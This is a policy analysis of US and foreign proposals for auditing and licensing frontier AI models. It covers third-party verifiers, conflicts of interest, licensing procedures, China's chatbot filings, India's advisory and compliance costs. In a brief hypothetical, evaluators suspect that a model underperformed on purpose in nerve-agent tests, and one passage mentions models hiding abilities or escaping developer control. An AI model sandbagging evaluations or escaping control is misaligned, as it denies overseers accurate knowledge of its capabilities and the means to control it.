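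The bill protects licensed IVOs from claims over catastrophes caused by models they assessed, except where wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. A company that lost a $2 billion factory would have no claim against the IVO, even if the IVO had lied. Some protection may keep small firms in the market, but immunity this broad removes one of the usual penalties for careless work and leaves the threat of losing the licence as the main deterrent.

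### Payment and conflicts of interest

Under the July text, a compliance auditor and the developer it audits may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The developer may still choose and pay its auditor.

The bill leaves most rules on IVOs' conflicts of interest to regulation. Those regulations must require IVOs to disclose their funding sources and check their own staff and leaders for ties to the industry. The lead assessor must certify in each report that the IVO has no conflict of interest. But the bill doesn't create a public fund to pay IVOs, assign them to developers at random, or limit the share of income an IVO may get from one client. It requires each very large developer to "retain" an IVO, which presumably means choosing and paying it.

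IVOs will find it hard to be independent of the industry when its developers are also their customers. Suppose six developers need IVOs and pay equal fees, and the IVOs have no other business. A single IVO serving all six would get about 17% of its income from each, already above the usual cap on income from one client in other professions. If three IVOs split the developers equally, each would have two clients and get half its income from each.

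### The June, July and November versions

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. The 269-page draft also covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). It already included IVOs. *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, lists "large frontier developer" among the definitions but not "very large frontier developer", so the top tier seems to have been added in July.

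The dispute over the June draft was mostly about its plan to override state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The House Democratic Commission on AI came out against the draft within hours. Over the next seven weeks, the sponsors separated the frontier rules from the rest and narrowed the clause on state laws, according to Capitol Releases.

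Even the narrower clause would have barred states from imposing their own rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, incident reporting, outside audits or independent verification for frontier developers. Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Illinois could therefore have lost its audit requirement before the first audit was due.

The July bill also does less for whistleblowers than the June draft. The June draft protected employees who report problems, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, while Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the July bill gives them no way to report a violation. Because an IVO sees what the company shows it, employees may know about things the IVO doesn't.

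On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues report that the revision no longer overrides stronger state laws. It keeps the IVOs and the government's power to block dangerous models, and still sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte hasn't formally joined it, though Trahan says they are still talking. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced in the new Congress.

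If state laws stay in place, developers could face more audits. A very large developer might need an auditor for Illinois, another for the federal compliance check, and an IVO. The first two could do much of the same work, so the cost would depend on whether Illinois and the Under Secretary accepted a single report.

### The case for competing verifiers

Supporters argue that private firms can keep up with AI better than a government department. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes IVOs as "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" and says they can use the same technologies as the laboratories they assess. Private firms can also pay more. A federal office that needs someone who understands both virology and language models competes with employers that offer several times a civil servant's salary.

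Fathom, an organisation that promotes IVOs, likes the bill's combination of one public standard and several ways to test for it. An IVO that finds a better method for exposing a model that hides its abilities can use it immediately, and competitors have a reason to catch up. The government can remove an IVO that does poor work. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, the think tank Foundation for American Innovation adds that this arrangement would draw on the specialists' expertise and capacity, while the Department of Commerce would set the licensing criteria and step in only for imminent catastrophic risks.

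### Would verifiers compete by being lenient?

Competition among verifiers improves assessments in the ways that developers want. A developer may want a thorough assessment, because an accident could ruin it, but it may also want a quick one with few criticisms. The threat of losing their certification did not keep pollution auditors honest in Gujarat, India.

Fathom replies that a lenient IVO would lose its licence, but that would happen only if somebody noticed the leniency. Waiting for accidents is a poor way to discipline IVOs. An IVO that accepted safeguards leaving a 2% chance of catastrophe each year would have about an 82% chance of getting through ten years without one, and in that time it could take many clients from stricter competitors.

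The July bill does better by letting the Under Secretary order a further assessment at any time to reproduce or check an IVO's findings, and revoke a licence for inadequate safeguards even if nobody has been hurt. The further assessments resemble the re-checks of auditors' readings in Gujarat, but they would be optional, and an Under Secretary with few staff or little political support might order hardly any. Re-checking a fixed share of assessments, chosen at random, would make the threat of being checked more credible.

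### Can companies write their own standards?

A company audited against its own promises has a reason to promise little. A promise to "test for biological risks where appropriate" is much easier to meet than a fixed set of tests with a failing score. The compliance audit in the FRONTIER Act has this weakness, and so would any audit under Illinois law that measured a company only against its own framework.

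The federal bill limits the problem by making the government set minimum requirements for frameworks. The IVO could also report that a vague promise is inadequate, but only very large developers would have an IVO. A developer with $4 billion in three-year revenue would have the annual audit but no IVO, so the quality of the minimum requirements would matter most for companies in the middle tier.

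Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight would begin too late without independent verification and records made at the time of decisions. An assessor who arrives five months after a release may find a memo explaining why the company thought the model was safe, while notes from the day of the decision might show that engineers had asked for more testing. The bill requires developers and IVOs to keep assessment reports and supporting materials for at least five years, but this helps only if someone made useful records at the time.

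### Are there enough qualified firms?

Qualified evaluators are scarce and many of them hold shares in AI developers, so the independence rules would be hard to write. A strict rule would exclude some of the best evaluators, but loosening it would make the licence less meaningful.

The FRONTIER Act deals with this partly by allowing subcontracting. An accounting firm could hold the licence and hire a small biosecurity group for the part of the assessment that needs biologists. The group would have to meet the same conflict and confidentiality rules, and the accounting firm would remain responsible for the whole report. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would also report each year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence.

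The duty to hire an IVO begins one year after the government first licenses one with room for a client, so a single small IVO could trigger the duty for every very large developer. Unlike Europe's voluntary code, the July bill makes no exception for a company that can't find a qualified evaluator. If only one IVO were ready in time, developers would have to compete for it, and the Under Secretary would find it very difficult to revoke its licence.

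The licensing office could also be understaffed. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that the bill creates the Under Secretary's post in a single line of its definitions, then makes the Under Secretary responsible for the rules for frameworks and for licensing and supervising IVOs. Most of the replies to the critics depend on a strong office, because it would have to judge each applicant's methods, order the re-checks and decide when a verifier had become too lenient.

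## Approval before release: licensing the model itself

The FRONTIER Act would let a developer release its model unless the government ordered it to stop. Licensing instead makes release unlawful until the developer has persuaded officials that the model is safe enough.

The difference between auditing and licensing matters most when the tests are inconclusive. Suppose evaluators spend six weeks trying to get a model to help with a nerve agent. They fail, but two of them suspect that the model was underperforming on purpose. An auditor would record the suspicion, and the company could release the model anyway. Under licensing, the company couldn't release the model until somebody resolved the doubt or the government decided to accept the risk.

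### From application to withdrawal

Governments already license medicines, aircraft and nuclear power stations. A licence for AI models would probably follow similar steps:

1. **Application.** The developer describes the model, its safeguards and the planned release, and pays a fee. Officials check that the file is complete.
2. **Testing.** Government staff or approved outsiders test the model and may ask for more evidence.
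3. **Decision.** The regulator approves the model, refuses it or sends the developer away to fix something.
4. **Conditions.** The licence may limit who can use the model, require monitoring or forbid certain changes without fresh approval.
5. **Appeal.** A developer that disagrees asks for a review inside the agency, and then goes to court.
6. **Withdrawal.** The regulator suspends or cancels the licence if the developer breaks the conditions or new evidence shows that the model is dangerous. (A company can switch off a model on its own servers, but nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded.)

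The application fee may be the smallest cost of licensing. A laboratory with $60 million in the bank that spends $5 million a month, and earns nothing until its first model goes on sale, would spend $20 million during a four-month wait for a decision. That is a hundred times as much as an application fee of $200,000. Its rivals' models would also improve during the wait, so its own model may sell for less when it comes out.

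Uncertainty about the decision adds to this. If 30% of applications fail each time and each attempt takes four months, the average wait is 5.7 months. About one applicant in eleven fails twice and waits at least a year, by which time this laboratory has run out of money. Clear criteria would help because the developer could run the tests itself and fix any problems before applying.

Officials also have a reason to be slow, since they would be blamed for approving a model that causes a disaster, while few people would notice the benefits lost by delaying a harmless one for six months. Some excess caution may be justified when a mistake could kill thousands of people, but it would be wasteful for a model that could do little harm.

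A legal deadline limits the delay only if the law also settles what happens when officials miss it. If a missed deadline counts as approval, an understaffed office will let through models that nobody has examined, but if it counts as refusal, models will be blocked just because the queue is long. Many regulators can also pause the deadline by asking for more information.

Licensing is also hard to apply to updates, because developers change their models often. Requiring a new application for every change would delay security fixes along with other updates, but ignoring changes would leave the license covering an outdated version. The EU's "substantial modification" test is one way to decide which changes need a new review, though the EU's notified bodies don't have to judge whether a new version is better at helping people make weapons.

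### The proposals of 2023 to 2025

Model licensing became a serious proposal in Washington on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified before a Senate subcommittee. He proposed an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. He also told the senators that new rules shouldn't stop smaller companies, researchers and open-source projects from innovating. Six days later, in a blog post titled *Governance of superintelligence*, OpenAI wrote that models below a significant capability threshold should not require licences or audits.

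The subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a one-page framework that September. Under it, an independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To get a licence, companies would need programmes for risk management, testing before release, data governance and incident reporting. The framework had no exemption for small companies or open-source developers. A start-up selling face recognition to shops could therefore have needed a licence, even if its model had cost very little to train.

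Four other senators proposed a narrower scope for licensing in April 2024. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, published by the Office of Sen. Jack Reed, describes federal oversight of frontier models' hardware, development and deployment, aimed at biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. Licences would be graded, so a developer could release a low-risk frontier model openly but could offer a riskier one only to vetted customers. Open developers would not be exempt, but they would have a way to get approval.

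Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and forbid anyone to deploy one without complying with a federal testing programme, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and a violation would cost at least $1 million a day. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the Department of Energy would have 90 days to start the programme.

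The bill would require developers to take part in the tests before deploying a model, but not to pass them. Permanent rules would come later. The text on Congress.wiki calls for a plan that uses the test results to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements. Testing first makes sense if nobody yet knows what a failing result looks like, but developers would be handing over their most valuable secrets before they knew how the government would use the findings.

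CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI openly advocated licensing in 2023, but that the federal government later worried about overregulation and opposed state laws on frontier AI. CSIS saw a consensus emerging that was much milder than licensing and centred on developers adopting and publishing safety frameworks.

### Is a licence worth it?

*Frontier AI Regulation*, which Markus Anderljung and colleagues published in July 2023, makes the fullest early case for licensing. Several of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. The paper argues that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to make a released model reliably safe, and that copies can spread quickly. Punishing a company afterwards may come too late if the harm is large and the model has already spread widely.

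Anderljung and colleagues propose safety standards, registration and reporting, and a way to make developers comply. A licence is the strongest compliance measure they discuss. They consider it justified only for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches look inadequate, and warn that requiring one for the models of 2023 could be excessive. They also distinguish a licence to deploy a model from a licence to develop it. A development licence is much more intrusive, but a deployment licence does not address models that are stolen before release or used only within the company.

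Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, rejected licensing in June 2023 in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They argue that the government would have to stop everyone without a licence from training a capable model, which gets harder as training gets cheaper. They also argue that licensing would concentrate the market in a few companies, and that if thousands of products relied on the same few models, a single flaw could affect all of them. They would rather strengthen the things attackers target, for example by finding and fixing software bugs sooner.

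The two sides disagree partly about how long licensing needs to work. If the cost of training a model with a given ability halves every year, a $100 million model costs about $3 million to reproduce after five years. A regulator that can monitor a handful of companies in the first year may face hundreds of developers by the fifth. Licensing can still be worthwhile if society uses those years to improve its defences against that ability. But it won't permanently stop others from developing the ability, and a national licence won't bind developers abroad.

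Neel Guha and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, make a more practical objection in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, circulated in late 2023. They ask whether the technology and institutions exist to carry out each of four policies, namely disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. Licensing requires criteria for deciding which models are safe and an agency whose staff can apply them. Without these, they argue, licensing may protect established companies while doing little for safety.

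Recent sources suggest that licensing still lacks clear criteria. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined OpenAI's published blueprint for a federal framework and found that its most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks, depend on methods that don't exist yet. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* concedes that nobody can say when a model has been tested enough to count as safe. It supports licensing private verifiers, partly on the grounds that the money and talent they attract will improve the tests.

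Supporters of model licensing can reply that weak tests are a reason to hold a model back. But a regulator with no pass mark has to either refuse every model it is unsure about, which could be all of them, or approve models on judgement and call that a safety decision. The case for licensing is therefore stronger for some dangers than for others. If a test can show that a model gives a novice working instructions for a weapon, a regulator has good grounds to refuse a licence, though it has much weaker grounds to grant one just because a test didn't show this.

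### What the White House does now

Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act, a Senate bill, would formalise the Trump administration's present practice, which is voluntary on paper. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the administration's attitude changed remarkably in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cyberattack and defence. Officials had spent the preceding months dismissing concerns about AI and national security.

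In June an executive order set up voluntary federal reviews of frontier models (Your AI Reference, *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act*, 2026). A second order came on 29 September, together with an accord that six companies signed. At the launch, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

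The signatories are SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. On 3 December, they and the administration's AI task force set deadlines for four of the accord's goals, according to *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026). Each company has until 31 December to set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, in addition to hiring an outside auditor (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January.

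None of this makes it illegal to release a model without the government's approval. Hashim and colleagues' description is accurate only if companies treat an official's objection as a refusal. They may well, since a company that ignored an objection could lose government contracts. But the process is too secret for outsiders to tell how often officials have objected.

Under an informal system, a company could show officials a model on Monday and have an answer by Friday, with no application form or fee. But it would lack the protections of a proper licence. Officials don't have to meet a deadline or give written reasons, and the company has no formal refusal to challenge in court. Officials could also be stricter with a company they dislike than with a friendly one. A licensing law would give the government more power over developers but also limit how it could use that power. Americans for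 Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* recommends this kind of limit, a fair and clearly defined procedure for pausing, restricting or prohibiting a model in the most serious cases.

### The MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts

Two proposals from December 2026 would replace the informal arrangement with law. On 2 December, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat from California, announced the MONITOR Act the next day, according to Targeted News Service. In September he had called for "truly independent monitors within the AI companies" (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

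| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Announced for introduction in the Senate on 3 December | House discussion draft |
| Who tests the model | Private verifiers (IVOs) | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Condition for release | Government approval | Meeting safety standards that the government sets |
| Power to stop a model | Refusing approval, or blocking a dangerous model | The Commerce Secretary can block a release |
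| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force |

MONITOR is the clearer case of licensing because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee the evaluations. The private verifiers would presumably depend on developers for business, as under the FRONTIER Act, but this would matter more because developers couldn't release a model until the process was over. A company losing money every day it waited would have a strong reason to choose a verifier known for finishing in two weeks.

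SAFE would avoid that conflict of interest by placing government evaluators inside the companies to test models both before release and before internal use. A company might use its best model for months to write code or do research before offering it to anyone else, and a rule that applied only at release would not cover that period.

Unlike MONITOR, SAFE doesn't quite require a licence, but it comes close. Models would have to meet the government's standards, and the Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. In practice, the difference from licensing would depend on whether a company could release a model before the evaluators had finished. If it had to wait, the delay would block release just as a refusal would, whereas if it could go ahead, the Secretary would need a reason to stop it.

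The draft would also let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre regulate development by requiring companies to observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the centre could use this authority to ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would give them a reason to be careful beyond passing the government's tests.

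The sponsors had published an outline two weeks earlier. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) mentions civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. In it, Maloy argued that companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before their models are widely used. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text.

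Both proposals concern frontier models, so a firm like Fernlight, which sells X-ray software, seems unlikely to be affected much by either. The threshold would matter more to a laboratory just below the frontier. Neither the sponsors' announcement nor Hashim and colleagues' summary gives a computing or revenue threshold, or mentions a licence fee. Judging by the bills' designs, developers would presumably pay their verifiers under MONITOR, as under the FRONTIER Act. Under SAFE, taxpayers would pay the evaluators unless the government charged for their time.

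A developer that releases four models a year and needs a separate assessment of each would pay $1.2 million to $2.4 million a year, based on Brundage and colleagues' estimate for a limited audit. A company that earns $10 million a day from a new model would lose $300 million in sales from a one-month delay, although some customers would buy later. Such a developer would care far more about how long it waits for approval than about the fee.

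Timing is a weakness of both proposals. SAFE would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost at once, but most of its measures would begin only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in June 2027, those measures would begin in December 2028. Schiff will almost certainly have to reintroduce MONITOR in the new Congress.

### A power to block is narrower than a licence

Other proposals would let companies release their models by default but allow the government to intervene. In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating such a bill, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a summary of a Reuters report. Developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the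 decision in federal court. The negotiators hadn't settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests. Their draft would also override state AI laws.

Anthropic circulated a narrower draft bill. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine companies periodically and report any such imminent risk within 72 hours. Companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result.

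A narrow test gives developers certainty and makes it harder for officials to block a model for political reasons. It also puts the burden of proof on the government, which has to show that a danger is imminent while the company holds most of the evidence. In the nerve-agent example, two evaluators' suspicions would probably not be enough. (They would not count at all under Anthropic's draft if the risk were purely chemical, since its list names only biological weapons.)

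Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is today. An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies" that the company had advocated since June. Hashim's objection is strongest if the draft would replace the government's other ways of stopping a model. If officials kept those, a narrow emergency power would add to them, though much less than a licence would.

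### China's registration of chatbots

China has something close to a licensing system. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since 15 August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for publicly available services that could influence opinion or mobilise people. Although the official term is filing, in practice a company needs approval from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before it can offer a chatbot to the general public. Research and internal use are exempt if the company doesn't offer the service to the public in China.

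The applicant first submits its documents to the provincial office of the CAC, which reviews them before the national office does. The company may carry out the security assessment itself or hire an outside body. A technical document of February 2024, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, sets the tests, and a national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. The 2024 version includes these pass marks:

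| Check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| People inspect training data | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| People inspect the model's answers | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

The last check stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses almost everything. The company must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords. The first category of tests is political and includes content that undermines state power or "core socialist values". Other tests cover discrimination, privacy and commercial violations.

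Running the four checks once isn't very expensive. At two minutes per item, one person could judge all 5,600 items in about 187 hours, or just under five weeks of full-time work. Writing the questions, cleaning the data and preparing the documents would take more time. Chinese consultancies and testing firms sell help with filings, but there seems to be no reliable public record of what they charge.

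Delays and officials' discretion may cost companies more than the tests. In July 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that CAC officials were putting their own questions to companies' models. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the newspaper that the company's model had failed the first time. The reasons weren't clear, despite the numerical pass marks, so staff asked other companies what to change. The model passed on the second attempt, and the whole process took months.

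By the end of 2024 the CAC had registered 302 services, 238 of them that year. Local offices registered a further 105 applications in 2024 through a lighter process, which is open to companies that build on a model the CAC has already registered. A small company can thus avoid much of the work by using a larger company's registered model, though it then depends on that company.

China's CAC handled about 20 new services a month in 2024, which weakens the claim that no government could license AI at scale. But its reviewers can judge most of a model's answers by reading them, whereas testing whether a model can help with biological weapons requires specialists and possibly laboratory work. A model can also pass the CAC's review by learning to avoid forbidden topics, so passing is weak evidence of what it could do if someone removed its safeguards.

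### India's two-week permission rule

India tried to require permission with far less preparation. On 1 March 2024 its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told online platforms in an advisory that anyone who wanted to offer an "under-tested" or unreliable AI model to users in India would need the government's explicit permission and would have to label the model's output as possibly wrong. Platforms had 15 days to report what they had done to comply. The advisory came a week after a minister criticised Google's Gemini for its answer to a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist.

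The advisory didn't define "under-tested", name a test or explain how to apply. A start-up with a farming chatbot couldn't tell whether it needed permission or what evidence would be enough to get it. Founders and investors protested within days. Aravind Srinivas, head of the AI search company Perplexity, called the advisory a bad move by India. Pratik Desai, whose company makes AI for farmers, said he felt like a fool for bringing the technology to Indian agriculture.

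On 4 March the minister responsible, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said that only large platforms would need permission and start-ups would not. The advisory's text contained no such exemption. It was also doubtful whether an advisory could create a legal duty, and Chandrasekhar presented this one as a signal of future regulation. On 15 March the ministry issued a new version that dropped the permission requirement but kept the labelling requirement.

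India charged no fee and tested no models, but for two weeks companies had to consider postponing products or taking them offline. An exemption for start-ups in the original text might have prevented much of the protest. Large platforms would still have had to ask for permission without knowing when they would get it.

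## Whether the cost favours large companies

India's minister answered the protests of 2024 by promising to spare start-ups. Critics of compulsory assessment and model licensing have a similar worry about Europe and America: large companies will absorb the cost and end up with fewer competitors. Their argument has four steps:

1. An assessment costs a small firm nearly as much as a large one.
2. Some small firms can't earn enough to cover that cost, so they leave the market or never enter it.
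3. Large companies win the customers those firms would have served.
4. Large companies know this, and some of them support costly rules because of it.

Any of these can be false even if the earlier ones are true. The first is mostly right. In the examples based on BSI's prices, a company with €1 billion in revenue and sixty sites paid about twice as much as a five-person firm, though its revenue was more than 3,000 times as large. The other three are harder to settle.

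### The sales a firm needs

Call the cost of compliance F, the firm's revenue R, and its profit margin before that cost m. The firm breaks even when

m × R = F, or R = F ÷ m

The camera firm loses money by entering the market if its sales are below F ÷ m, the fixed cost of assessment divided by its margin on sales. With BSI's example fee of €40,595 and a margin of 20%, it needs sales of about €203,000 to break even. The cost of its own preparation raises that figure.

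| Cost to cover | F (€) | Sales needed at a 20% margin (€) | Sales needed at a 10% margin (€) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSI's fee for a micro firm | 32,476 | 162,380 | 324,760 |
| BSI's fee at full price | 40,595 | 202,975 | 405,950 |
| Full fee plus the CEPS study's estimate for preparation | 69,872 | 349,360 | 698,720 |
| Pellegrino and colleagues' estimate for a firm of 150 | 301,200 | 1,506,000 | 3,012,000 |

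A company's margin matters as much as the cost of assessment. A pure software company that keeps 60% of each sale could cover BSI's full fee with sales of only €68,000.

The table is also based on the assumption that the firm must earn the money back within a year. Over a certificate's four-year life, the camera firm's fees came to €77,251, or about €19,300 a year, which it could cover with annual sales of €97,000. But much of the first bill is due before the first sale. A firm with investors can wait to recover the money, while one without them may be unable to start, even if its product would eventually have made a profit.

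A high enough cost can keep large companies out of a market as well as small ones. Suppose the casinos in a small country spend €1 million a year on recognition cameras, which gives the suppliers a combined profit of €200,000 before the cost. If the cost is €40,595 a year for each firm, the market can support four firms of equal size but not five. If it is €301,200, even a firm with the whole market would lose money, so the casinos would have no supplier.

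### How a large company can gain from a rule that costs it money

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explain why a company might welcome an expensive rule. Their model has one dominant firm and many small rivals that accept whatever price it sets. If a rule makes each unit more expensive for the small firms to produce, they sell less, more customers turn to the dominant firm, and it can charge more. It profits if the price at which it can sell its old output rises by more than its own average cost. That price rise is

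c ÷ (1 + e ÷ ((1 − s) × k))

Here c is the increase in the small firms' cost of producing one more unit, s is the dominant firm's market share, and e and k are elasticities. When the price rises by 1%, customers buy e% less and small firms produce k% more.

Suppose the rule adds €9 to the small firms' cost per unit, the dominant firm has 60% of the market, e is 1 and k is 2. The price then rises by €4. If the dominant firm's average cost rises by only €1, it makes €3 more on every unit. The gain is larger when customers have little choice but to buy.

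Salop and Scheffman suggest that a compulsory product standard might exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing. They also describe an industry-wide wage agreement that raised costs more for small firms, which relied on labour, than for large ones, which relied on machinery.

The early theory dealt mainly with costs that rise with output, but most of the cost of an AI assessment is fixed. Hviid and Olczak's *Raising rivals fixed costs* extends the theory to fixed costs. A rival that stays in business has no reason to sell less because of a fixed cost, so the large company gains mainly if some rivals leave the market or never enter it. To recover its own fee, the large company has to win F ÷ m in new sales, which is again €203,000 in the BSI example.

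Suppose ten camera firms with €150,000 each in sales leave the market, and a large company takes over a third of their business. It gains €500,000 in sales and €100,000 in profit, more than twice its €40,595 fee. If the casinos do without cameras instead, the large company pays the fee and gains no sales.

A critique from the Cato Institute calls the theory no more valid than the largely abandoned idea that companies sell below cost to ruin their rivals. The theory is also doubtful in practice because a company that lobbies for a costly rule pays for the lobbying itself, while its large competitors share the benefit. Legislators may also later make the rule stricter than the company wanted.

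### Self-interest or concern about safety?

A company that sincerely fears dangerous AI and one that wants fewer competitors may ask for the same law. Several kinds of evidence could help to tell them apart:

- **Cheaper alternatives.** A company concerned about safety should be happy for the government to pay for small firms' assessments. A company that wants to exclude them has a reason to object.
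- **Existing products.** A request to exempt everything already on sale protects the companies that are already selling.
- **Earlier conduct.** It is a good sign if a company paid for thorough outside tests before any law required them, and kept doing so when its rivals didn't.
- **Changes of mind.** A company that opposed assessment when it was small and supports it now that it is large has some explaining to do, though it may have learned something about the risks.
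- **Private documents and share prices.** Internal memos may discuss the effect on rivals. If a large company's shares rise on news of a rule that will cost it money, investors may expect it to gain customers.

This evidence leaves OpenAI's motives for its 2023 lobbying unclear. Sam Altman asked for small companies to be spared, which suggests OpenAI was not trying to crush start-ups, but a high threshold would still have covered its closest competitors.

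A company's motives for supporting a rule can also be mixed, and they don't settle whether the rule is worth having. A company may support a good law out of self-interest, or sincerely support one that ruins small firms for little benefit.

The AI Act's exemption for high-risk systems already on sale gives established sellers an advantage. A camera firm that enters the market in 2028 has to pay for an assessment, while a rival that started selling in 2027 may not have to. The exemption protects small early sellers as well as large ones.

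### Europe's medical-device rules

Medical devices are the closest comparison, because the EU uses notified bodies for them too. The EU tightened its rules after a scandal over Poly Implant Prothèse's breast implants, which contained industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade material that the notified body had approved. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) took effect in May 2021, and a companion regulation on diagnostic tests followed a year later. Both require more clinical evidence and apply to products that were already on sale.

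The European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU) 2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025) includes average costs under the MDR for manufacturers' most recent certificates:

| Item | Manufacturer's total cost (€) | Notified body's fee (€) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality-management certificate | 882,988 | 48,968 |
| Its yearly upkeep | 73,244 | 23,469 |
| Product certificate | 385,617 | 68,309 |
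| Its yearly upkeep | 48,503 | 16,571 |

The fee for a quality-management certificate is less than 6% of the total. The comparison is rough because the totals come from a survey of manufacturers (56 of them for the first figure) and the fees from a survey of notified bodies. Medical devices can also need clinical data that recruitment software doesn't. Even so, anyone who looks only at the assessor's fees will probably badly underestimate the burden on small firms. At a 20% margin, a manufacturer needs €4.4 million in sales to cover the first figure, or about €1.25 million a year if it spreads the cost over five years and includes upkeep.

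Large device manufacturers paid 165% more than small and medium-sized ones for their latest quality-management certificate. A large company with a hundred times the revenue of a smaller one would therefore have spent a far smaller share of its revenue on the certificate. The European Commission could not tell whether company size or the risk of the devices explained the difference in price.

Delays added to the cost. A new certificate covering both quality management and a product usually takes 13 to 24 months, and manufacturers account for about half of that. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a 2026 review, gives median totals of 19 to 22 months for medical devices, though these come from an industry survey whose respondents chose to take part. From 2028, every notified body will have to publish its own median time.

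The shortage of notified bodies was worst at the beginning. Designation under the MDR took 1,041 days on average, but only 745 for the most recent applicants. By late 2025 there were 51 notified bodies for medical devices, and manufacturers no longer considered capacity the main problem. A similar shortage in AI may pass, but a start-up with a year of funding could fail before then.

Many manufacturers say they have withdrawn products. RAPS's *EU-commissioned study finds MDR, IVDR have dampened medical device investment* summarises research by the consultancy EY, which found that more than half of companies had reduced their range and that 17% had stopped producing devices because of certification costs and paperwork. MedTech Europe (2025), the industry's lobby group, reports that certification and upkeep cost up to twice as much as under the old law, or more. Products for rare diseases seem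 especially at risk of withdrawal. In 2024, only 52% of manufacturers in a MedTech Europe survey intended to move their devices for small patient groups to the new rules.

Team-NB (2026), which represents notified bodies, replies that all 50 together earned €475 million from certificates in 2024, about 0.28% of a €170 billion market. This is a fair answer to the claim that the fees cause the whole industry's troubles. But a market-wide average is a poor guide to the burden on a firm with one product and few customers, and it leaves out the manufacturers' own costs, which are much larger.

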